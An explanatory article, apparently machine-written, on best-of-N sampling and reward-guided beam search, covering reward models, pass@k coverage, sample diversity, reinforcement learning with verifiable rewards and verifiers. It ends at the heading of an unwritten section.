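# Best-of-N Sampling and Beam Search Guided by Reward Models

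## Drawing several answers and keeping the best one

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model. The model writes N answers to one prompt, a scorer gives each a number, and the user sees only the answer with the highest number. Step-level beam search applies the same idea repeatedly to partly written answers. Both methods use extra computation when the model generates answers, which researchers call inference-time or test-time compute. Neither changes the model's parameters, so both work on a model that somebody else trained, as long as one can draw answers from it. Best-of-N is also called "rejection sampling" or "reranking" in some papers.

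### Why one prompt has many answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over all possible answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, and it writes an answer by drawing from that distribution. A fixed model that generates the answers is called the reference policy ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions). The N answers drawn for one prompt are called the candidate pool.

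How much the draws differ depends on the temperature $T$. The model divides every logit by $T$ before converting the logits to probabilities, so a token's probability is proportional to $e^{\text{logit}/T}$. If there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the model picks the likelier one 73% of the time at $T=1$, 88% at $T=0.5$ and 62% at $T=2$. At $T=0$ it always takes the top token and all N candidates would be identical, so Best-of-N needs a positive temperature.

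The best temperature has to be found by trial. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used $T=0$ when the model had one guess per problem and $T=0.7$ when it had 100, because those settings gave the best results. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested temperatures from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, drawing 1,024 answers per question at every positive temperature. Average accuracy hardly changed, but temperature did affect results on the hardest questions. On one competition problem, for example, a small model found the answer in 2 of 1,024 attempts at $T=0.7$ and in none at $T=0.9$.

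Some of that is probably luck, since a model that solves a problem in 2 of every 1,024 attempts on average would still fail all 1,024 in about one run in seven. But as a control, Wu and colleagues also drew 13,312 answers at a single temperature, as many as thirteen temperatures would use at 1,024 each. After excluding lucky guesses, they solved no more problems than with 1,024 answers. Spreading the draws over temperatures raised the share of solved problems by 6.67 percentage points, or two problems on a 30-problem exam.

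### Where the score comes from

Tasks such as summarizing or giving advice have no answer key, so the usual scorer is a reward model, which is trained to take a prompt and an answer and return one number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the recipe that most later work follows. They showed paid labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better, and they released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Then they took a language model already trained to summarize, added an output that produces a single number, and trained it to predict the labelers' choices.

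The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $y_w$ is the answer that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a labeler prefers either answer. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters until the choices that people really made come out as probable as possible.

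The formula uses only the differences between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every score would not change the fit to the data. A score of 2 therefore means nothing on its own. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. Best-of-N does not need a fixed zero point because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

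The proxy reward is the score used to select an answer, and the true reward is the quality that score is meant to measure. The two differ for several reasons. People disagree about quality. In the summarization project, two researchers judging the same pair of summaries agreed 73% of the time. The reward model also has limited capacity and was trained on a modest number of comparisons from a narrow range of texts.

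A reward model can also learn biases, as Stiennon and colleagues found when theirs overrated length. They asked labelers to improve summaries with minimal edits and checked whether the edited version got the higher score. When the edits made the summary shorter, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators chose it 76.4% of the time.

Some scorers, called verifiers, are built to check correctness rather than to predict preferences. A verifier can be a trained model, a second language model told to check the work, a set of software tests or a proof checker.

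### The procedure, with an example

For a prompt $x$, a reference policy $\pi$, a scorer $r$ and a number N:

1. Draw $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$.
2. Compute the score $r(x, y_i)$ of each one.
3. Return the $y_i$ with the highest score.

Suppose a model samples four summaries of a post whose writer has a job offer in another city, has to reply by June, and wants advice. The scores and true quality values are invented and use the same scale.

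| Draw | Summary | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives the offer, the move and the deadline, then stops | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Gives the offer, leaves out the deadline | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Says that someone wants advice about work | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Gives the same facts as draw 1, then repeats them at length | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Best-of-4 returns the fourth summary, which has a true quality of 0.8. That is better than the average of 0.5 for a summary taken at random from this pool, but worse than the best summary, at 1.5. The scorer is good by ordinary standards, since it puts five of the six possible pairs in the right order. Its single mistake is on the top two candidates, the only place where a mistake changes the output. With N = 3, the method would have returned the first summary, so the extra draw made the result worse.

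Liu and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead, because its error on the chosen answer is what matters, and selection favors answers whose scores are too high.

### The same selection on unfinished answers

Best-of-N selects an answer only after every candidate is complete. This can waste computation on a long mathematical solution, because a mistake in the second line may spoil the twenty lines after it. Step-level beam search selects earlier, by extending several partial solutions by one reasoning step, scoring them, keeping the best few and repeating until the solutions are finished. It needs a scorer that can judge unfinished work, normally a process reward model, which scores individual steps, rather than an outcome reward model, which scores only finished solutions. In machine translation and summarization, "beam search" traditionally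 means keeping the word sequences to which the language model assigns the highest probability, with no separate scorer. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar method to agents, which are models that act through tools over many turns. At each turn, one model proposes several possible next actions and a second, off-the-shelf model picks one, without simulating what each action would lead to.

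### What decides the result

A scorer can only choose among the answers the model wrote, which limits best-of-N sampling on hard problems. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts, a pool of 16 candidates has about a 3% chance of containing a solution. The fraction of problems with at least one correct candidate is called coverage, and it is the maximum fraction that selection can get right.

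The scorer then has to rank that answer above the rest. When a pool contains a correct answer but the system returns a wrong one, drawing more answers is not the obvious remedy. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) interprets such cases as evidence that verification could be improved. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, isolated the scorer's effect by generating 16 answers per prompt with one small model and having many reward models choose from the same pools. Reward models' average scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results in this best-of-16 test. Users can therefore learn a good deal about a scorer from the benchmark before using it, though the correlation was weaker on some tasks, including following precise instructions.

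In best-of-N, N determines how strongly the rule selects. With N = 1 there is no selection, and as N grows the winner comes from further out in the upper tail of the scores. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats N as a trade of computation against reward, in which each additional answer adds less reward than the one before. If the score were the true reward, the only drawback of a large N would be the extra computation.

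When a proxy selects the answer, a large N can do harm. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), three language models answered grade-school math problems, and a general-purpose reward model selected among their answers. The selected answer's score kept rising with N, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. This is overoptimization, and it can't be detected from the scores alone.

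The case against best-of-N depends partly on how performance is measured. Earlier theoretical work measured the expected true reward and found best-of-N suboptimal. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead measured the win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats an answer from a comparison policy. They proved that under mild conditions, a properly tuned best-of-N is optimal by that measure. Because the result requires tuning, it doesn't justify drawing as many answers as the budget allows.

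### From summarization to parallel sampling

Ranking a model's own samples was already in use by 2020, when Nichols and colleagues applied it to collaborative storytelling with human preferences as the training signal. That same year, Stiennon and colleagues built their final summarization system with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters to raise the reward, and used best-of-N to compare scorers with little compute. They chose the best summary from increasingly large sets of samples, using either the reward model's score or ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a human-written summary. Human-judged quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under the reward model, and at a much lower level.

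A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made the method part of their finished system in *WebGPT*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references, drew 4, 16 or 64 answers per question, and returned the one that a reward model ranked highest. They left reinforcement learning out of their main systems because it added no significant benefit on top of this selection. Cobbe and colleagues applied the approach to math word problems, which have a definite answer, by training a verifier to pick one of 100 solutions.

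In 2024, researchers began to scale up the number of samples, much as they had scaled model size. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) showed that coverage often grows log-linearly with the number of samples over four orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in samples adds roughly the same number of percentage points.

Large developers also adopted parallel sampling. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using the equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scoring model. Anthropic did not offer this method in its deployed model at the time. Google describes its Gemini 3 Deep Think mode as exploring several hypotheses in parallel, and OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute.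 That term covers best-of-N but also other methods, such as taking a majority vote among the answers, which needs no scorer.

### Selection inside training

Developers use the same procedure to produce training data. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a loop in which developers sample several responses to a prompt, rank them, keep only the top one or few, and fine-tune the model on those. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, the developers drew only four reasoning attempts per question and kept those whose final answer passed an automatic check. They favored questions on which the remaining attempts agreed, to guard against lucky guesses, and then trained a fresh copy of the model on the result.

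Fine-tuning a model on best-of-N winners means the developer generates the discarded answers only once, instead of for every prompt, and each user can then get a better answer from a single draw. The reward model's errors also last longer. If a reward model overrates length, best-of-N at the moment of use returns one padded summary, and replacing the reward model fixes the problem for the next prompt. But a model fine-tuned on thousands of padded winners will write padded summaries even when no reward model is used.

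## The candidate pool: coverage and diversity

Coverage is the fraction of problems with at least one correct candidate in the pool. It equals the success rate a system would have if its scorer never made a mistake. Real scorers do make mistakes, so real systems have lower success rates than their coverage, sometimes much lower.

### Estimating coverage

Suppose that each draw solves a given problem with probability $p$. Then $k$ independent draws all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

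$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Averaging this number over all problems in a benchmark gives pass@k, another name for coverage with $k$ candidates.

Researchers don't know $p$, so they have to estimate it. If they draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and substitute $c/n$ for $p$ in the pass@$k$ formula, the result is too low on average when $k > 1$. For example, suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and researchers estimate pass@2 from two answers. A quarter of the time both answers are wrong and the formula gives 0. Half the time one is right and it gives 75%. In the remaining quarter both are right and it gives 100%. These estimates average 62.5%.

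*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, gives the estimator that most later work uses:

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator counts the ways to choose $k$ answers from the $n$, and the numerator counts the ways to choose only wrong ones. Subtracting the fraction from 1 gives the share of $k$-answer pools that contain a correct answer. In the two-draw example, the estimates are 0%, 100% and 100%, and their expected value is the true 75%. If a model gets 2 answers right out of 10, its estimated pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or 77.8%. Putting 0.2 into the simple formula would give 67.2%.

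The estimator needs independent draws. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations that use $n$ for the number of test cases in a single submission, since these are not separate attempts. Draws are also not independent when a model sees its earlier candidates while writing new ones, as in some of the methods described below.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In 2024 most users and developers still gave a model one attempt per problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, up to 10,000 attempts per problem on competitive programming, formal proofs and two sets of math word problems. They also tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real GitHub issues that a model has to resolve by editing the code. They allowed only 250 attempts per issue on this benchmark to limit the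 cost.

Coverage on SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, exceeding the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system at the time. Weak models gained the most in relative terms. Gemma-2B's coverage of the programming problems rose from 0.02% to 7.1% over 10,000 attempts. However, eight Pythia models solved none of these problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

Brown and colleagues fitted many of their curves with

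$$c \approx \exp(a\,k^{b}),$$

where $c$ is now coverage, $k$ is the number of samples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants, both negative for a curve that rises toward 1. A curve drawn through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has $a=-1.84$ and $b=-0.21$. It predicts 27% coverage at five attempts, and the measured value was 29.6%. The formula fits some other cases badly, such as the smaller Llama model on formal proofs.

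Coverage grows slowly across a benchmark even though, for any single problem, the chance that every sample fails shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time is almost certain to be solved within 50 samples. But a benchmark also contains problems that the model solves 1% or 0.1% of the time, and each tenfold increase in samples mostly adds solutions to the next-hardest group. The slope of the coverage curve therefore depends on how widely the problems differ in difficulty.

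The coverage figures are less reliable than they look. On SWE-bench Lite, the same tests are used to identify a correct fix and to score it, and a programmer with a new bug usually doesn't have those tests yet. About 11% of the issues also had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. On the math problems, Brown and colleagues counted a candidate as correct if its final answer was right, so a lucky guess would count too. They checked 105 such solutions to grade-school problems by hand and found sound reasoning in over 90%, so guessing doesn't explain most of the correct answers there.

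The more serious problem is selecting the correct answer from the pool. On MATH, the harder set of word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried three ways to choose an answer: a majority vote, the top score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised accuracy only from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 samples, that method chose a wrong answer on more than half of the problems even though the pool contained a correct one.

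### Equal averages, different pools

Average accuracy is a poor guide to what a pool will contain, because two models can both average 50% on a test with one attempt per problem and still have very different coverage. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time. It fails ten times in a row on about one problem in a thousand, so its coverage at ten samples is 99.9%. If the other model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, its coverage stays at 50% however many samples are drawn.

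A model with a lower average success rate can have the better pool. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical benchmark of three problems. One model solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one draw per problem, the first model is expected to solve 53% of the problems and the second 13%. With ten draws, both are at about 67%. With twenty, the second reaches 84%, while the first is still at 67% because it can improve only on the problem it almost never solves.

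When draws are independent, a problem's coverage for a fixed number of draws depends only on $p$, the probability that a single draw is correct. Ten different wrong answers are therefore no more useful than ten copies of one wrong answer. Diversity helps if some of the varied answers are better than the usual one. This is also true of tasks with no single right answer, since the best of ten near-identical summaries is hardly better than the average one.

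### Measuring diversity

For math problems, one can count the distinct final answers in a pool. This number is easy to compute and interpret, but it counts two different proofs of the same result as one answer, and it can't be used for essays or jokes, which have no final answer.

For open-ended text, researchers usually turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then measure the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", with 50 answers per request from each of 25 models at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. For randomly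 paired answers to different requests, it was between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the comparison with unrelated requests makes a similarity of 0.8 look higher than it is. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone even when they express different ideas. Among pairs of answers to the same request that did express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models' answers do repeat, but by less than the raw scores suggest. Nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear whether people would repeat themselves less.

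Embedding-based diversity scores can also rise when the ideas stay the same. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and the number of independent directions in which the embeddings varied rose from about 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, based on a language model's label for the idea in each answer, went from 3.34 to 3.99. That change is too small to distinguish from chance, so much of the added variety may have been in the wording.

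For programs, one can compare what the code does instead of its text. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives each candidate a list of partial scores, such as one per test, and measures the average distance between the lists. Two differently written programs that fail the same tests count as identical. This is the most relevant measure for selection, because a scorer can only use differences that affect the score, but it requires a task whose score splits into parts.

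### How post-training makes answers alike

Low temperature makes a model's answers more alike, for the reason given in the previous section. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, has a similar effect that users can't simply switch off. According to *PRISM* (2026), repeated sampling then produces the same few solutions, and rare but stronger ones become harder to find.

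Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the effect to the people who compare answers for reward models. Their hypothesis is that people prefer familiar text, so that the reward a model learns is

$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y\mid x) + \text{noise},$$

where $u(x,y)$ is the answer's true quality, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, and $\alpha$ measures how much people favor text that this model finds likely. To test it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities.

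Standard training maximizes this reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from $\pi_0$. The best policy under that objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Among answers of equal true quality, only the first factor matters, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 works like lowering the temperature. If the original model chose one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%, an exponent $1+\alpha/\beta$ of 5 changes the split to 88% and 12%. Even a perfect training algorithm would not prevent this, because the bias is in the data.

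Chat models receive prompts inside a fixed template that marks who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these templates also make answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even at a high temperature.

### Does reinforcement learning shrink the pool?

The most active dispute about diversity concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Developers use RLVR to train reasoning models, and it clearly improves their accuracy on a single attempt.

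*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on math, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems at small $k$, but the originals overtook them as $k$ grew. On the math benchmark Minerva, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 points at $k=128$. On one competition exam, the problems the trained model could solve were almost a subset of those the original could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to sample solutions it could already produce, but doesn't add new ones.

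Lucky guesses don't explain the original model's lead in coverage. Among the hardest grade-school problems it solved, 24 of 25 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the original's improved its coverage slightly, but it still trailed the original model.

Replies to Yue and colleagues include direct counterexamples. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a vision-language model solved none of the longer mazes in up to 512 attempts, but after RLVR it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both pass@1 and pass@256 for three model families. Its method gives the model hints from a teacher on problems it can't yet solve, so its results are a weaker challenge to Yue and colleagues, who had already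 found that training on a stronger model's solutions raises coverage.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the loss of coverage using the slope of the pass@k formula. A small increase in $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times that amount, which is close to zero once $p$ is more than a few multiples of $1/k$. RLVR typically makes eight attempts per problem during training. If even one succeeds, $p$ is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often, which reduces coverage on other problems. In the paper's experiment, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to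 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the original model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, puts most of the training on problems with no successes in eight attempts. The table compares it with GRPO, a standard RLVR algorithm, for one 7-billion-parameter math model.

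| Benchmark and training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, original model | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 93.0 |
| MATH-500, Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6 | 86.3 | 91.6 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025, original model | 7.4 | 16.0 | 26.4 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8 | 19.1 | 26.3 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025, Bayesian Boundary Gating | 9.9 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 63.3 |

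AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so GRPO's loss at 256 samples is two problems and the remedy's gain is three. Still, the results make it hard to argue that RLVR must shrink coverage. The shrinkage seems to come from the usual training recipe, at least in small models. How long to train remains disputed. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training first narrows the range of solvable problems and then widens it if continued, whereas Chen and colleagues found that longer training made coverage worse. They trained for 20 passes over the same set of about 7,500 problems, which may partly explain the difference.

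GRPO is ahead of the original model on both benchmarks at $k=4$, so these results are no reason to go back to the original model when drawing four candidates. The original model does better with larger pools, but a user benefits from this only with a scorer that can find one right answer among dozens of wrong ones.

### Ways to widen a pool

**Temperature.** The best temperature for a set of problems rises with the number of draws. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that for any single problem, the temperature that maximizes the success of one draw also maximizes the success of a hundred. But with more draws, easy problems get solved at both low and high temperatures, so the average success rate depends more on the hard ones. Suppose a low temperature solves an easy problem 80% of the time and a hard one 0.1% of the time, while a high temperature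 solves them 50% and 2% of the time. With one draw, the low temperature has the higher average success rate, 40% compared with 26%. With 100 draws, both temperatures almost certainly solve the easy problem, but the high temperature is much more likely to solve the hard one, so its average is 93% compared with 55%.

Wu and colleagues' 6.67-point gain from spreading draws over many temperatures, described in the previous section, suggests that mixing temperatures helps. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) tested this on four models and three benchmarks, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The best possible mix for each pool size beat any fixed single temperature by about 10% for at least some pool sizes, but most of that advantage disappeared when the single temperature was chosen to suit the pool size. An even spread over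 all temperatures did slightly worse than a well-tuned single one, but it is a sensible default for anyone who can't do that tuning.

**Different plans and prompts.** Temperature acts on one token at a time, so it may change a solution's phrasing but not its method. Alternatively, the model can write several different plans and then carry out each one. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) measured how many difficult programming problems such a system solved with four attempts at each, and found that raising the temperature of the planning step gave the largest and most consistent gain. Rewording the prompt takes less compute, but Schaeffer and colleagues' poet experiment suggests that it can change the style more than the substance.

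Zhang and colleagues' Verbalized Sampling prompt asks the model for several responses in one call, say five, together with the probability of each. They reason that a post-trained model asked for one joke returns its most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution of jokes returns something closer to the range it learned before post-training. In creative writing, the prompt raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking directly and recovered 66.8% of the diversity the model had before post-training. Quality drops if the prompt asks for too many responses in one call.

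Asking for probabilities may contribute little to the diversity that Verbalized Sampling produces. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts on questions with many valid answers and measured the share of those answers that a model listed. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request to list all answers found 92.8% of them, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt found 77.6%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

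It is also uncertain whether asking for several answers at once improves the one that selection returns. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared drawing 30 candidates singly and in groups of three, using small models without further training, and recorded the best score in each pool. Groups of three raised the best score from 0.423 to 0.506 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They lowered it from 0.714 to 0.334 on a maze task, and slightly on two other tasks. Larger models might do better, since Zhang and colleagues found that their prompt helps more capable models more.

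**Mixing models.** Drawing half of the pool from a second model helps if the two models fail on different problems. Suppose each model has a 20% chance per draw of solving any problem in one half of a benchmark and never solves the other half, and their halves don't overlap. Sixteen draws per problem from one model cover 49% of the problems, and eight from each cover 83%. If both models can solve only the same half, mixing them gains nothing. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models, and some models from different companies produced identical phrases. This gives reason to doubt that mixing helps on open-ended tasks, though similar wording doesn't prove that models make the same mistakes in math or code.

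**Training for the best of several.** Ordinary training rewards each answer separately, so a model has no reason to keep a second approach available. "Max@k" training rewards the best answer in a group. Vector Policy Optimization goes further and changes what counts as best. The model writes a set $S$ of three answers, each with a list of partial scores $r(x,y)$, and training maximizes

$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{y\in S}\; w^{\top} r(x,y)\Big],$$

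where $w$ is a random set of weights on the partial scores. Three copies of one good answer do well under some weights only. Three answers with different strengths do well under most. The table gives results on MuSiQue, where the model's score combines the correctness of the answer with that of its citations.

| Model | Diversity of the pool | Best score among 3 | Best score among 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
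| Original, one answer at a time | 0.634 | 0.310 | 0.423 |
| Original, three at a time | 0.855 | 0.402 | 0.506 |
| GRPO | 0.054 | 0.711 | 0.728 |
| Max@k training | 0.175 | 0.757 | 0.802 |
| Three at a time, ordinary reward | 0.814 | 0.599 | 0.633 |
| Vector Policy Optimization | 0.587 | 0.742 | 0.832 |

The original model produced the most varied pool but one of the worst best answers, so diversity scores alone are a poor guide. GRPO's pool was so uniform that the 27 extra candidates added less than 0.02. Vector Policy Optimization did best overall, with a pool whose diversity fell between those two. But on the mazes, the best of 30 answers from the original model scored 0.714, against 0.593 for Vector Policy Optimization and 0.432 for GRPO. Vector Policy Optimization also brought no advantage on a chat dataset where the partial scores nearly always agreed, because the answers there rarely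 had different strengths.

### When a wider pool gives a worse answer

All of the scores in that table assume a scorer that recognizes the best candidate. With an imperfect scorer, widening the pool can lower the quality of the answer that the user gets. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a useful approximation for the expected quality of the selected answer:

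$$\mathbb{E}[Q] \approx \mu_Q + \rho\,\sigma_Q\,k_N.$$

Here $\mu_Q$ is the average quality of the candidates, $\sigma_Q$ is their spread, $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the true quality, and $k_N$ is a factor that grows slowly with N. For normally distributed scores, $k_N$ is about 1.77 at N = 16.

Raising the temperature increases $\sigma_Q$ but usually lowers $\mu_Q$. It can also lower $\rho$, because the added candidates are unusual ones that the scorer scores less accurately. In an invented example, a pool of 16 candidates has an average quality of 0, a spread of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, so the selected answer has an expected quality of 1.06. If a higher temperature raises the spread to 1.5 but lowers the average to −0.2 and the correlation to 0.3, the expected quality of the best candidate rises from 1.77 to 2.45, but that of the selected answer falls to 0.60. The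 vision-language study describes the same pattern when a model's own confidence serves as the score. Its alternative is to alter the input slightly for each candidate and decode at temperature zero, which gives less spread, a higher average and candidates that the model's confidence ranks more reliably.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well among answers of similar quality, and also where the raters disagreed. Errors among similar answers matter little, since people like those answers about equally. Choosing a strange answer that the reward model overrates can do much more harm. Unit tests or a proof checker largely remove this danger, so a high temperature is safer with them than with a reward model. With a reward model, the temperature that maximizes coverage may be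 too high, and it is better to use the temperature that gives the best selected answers on problems with known solutions.

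## What can score a candidate: tests, trained verifiers and heuristics

Any procedure that gives each candidate a number can act as the scorer in best-of-N. The main choices are a program that checks the answer, a model trained to predict correctness, a language model that writes an assessment before its verdict, and a statistic from the generator (the model that wrote the candidates). They differ in the resources they need, the tasks they suit and the wrong answers they score highly.

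### Checks that a program can run

For code, the check runs a candidate program on a set of tests and records which ones it passes. For a formal proof, a proof checker accepts or rejects the whole proof. These checks need no training and usually take less compute than generating the candidate, although the test suite of a large software project can be slow.

A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, but the formal statement may not express what the user wanted to prove. Tests are less strict, because a wrong program can pass them all if none covers an input on which it fails. Pass or fail results also don't rank the candidates that pass, so if ten programs pass every test, the system needs another way to choose among them.

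Some requirements on ordinary text are just as easy to check. In one part of *RewardBench 2*, each request includes a condition such as "Answer without the letter u", and only one of four answers meets it. A few lines of code would find that answer every time. The reward model with the best overall score found it 66.3% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. But the code would also accept a useless answer that avoided the letter, so it works best alongside a reward model.

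### Verifiers trained on final answers

A user with a math question has no answer key, but a developer has one for the training problems. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from such a key to estimate the probability that a finished answer is correct. Cobbe and colleagues set the pattern in 2021 with GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. They trained their verifier on 7,500 of the problems, in three stages:

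1. Fine-tune the generator on the training problems for two passes.
2. Draw 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train a separate language model for one pass on these 750,000 labeled solutions to predict the label.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" trained its generator for only two passes through the data, because more training soon made the solutions less varied and reduced the share of problems with at least one correct solution among 100 samples. After every token, the verifier predicts whether the solution is correct. A verifier that predicted only at the end of the solution learned more easily at first, but it soon overfitted and ended up less accurate.

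On new problems, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size, which chose from 100 solutions, slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The gain was about the same as from a thirtyfold increase in model size. However, if computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes about seven times as much computation as writing one with the large model.

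Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400 and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a larger pool is more likely to contain. They used 100 candidates, which gave most of the benefit.

The labels are one source of error, since a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning counts as correct. Cobbe and colleagues also suspected that the verifier often used coarse heuristics instead of checking the argument. Selection worked well even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator, and a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. With few training problems, a verifier didn't help, probably because it memorized the correct answers.

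### Scoring each step

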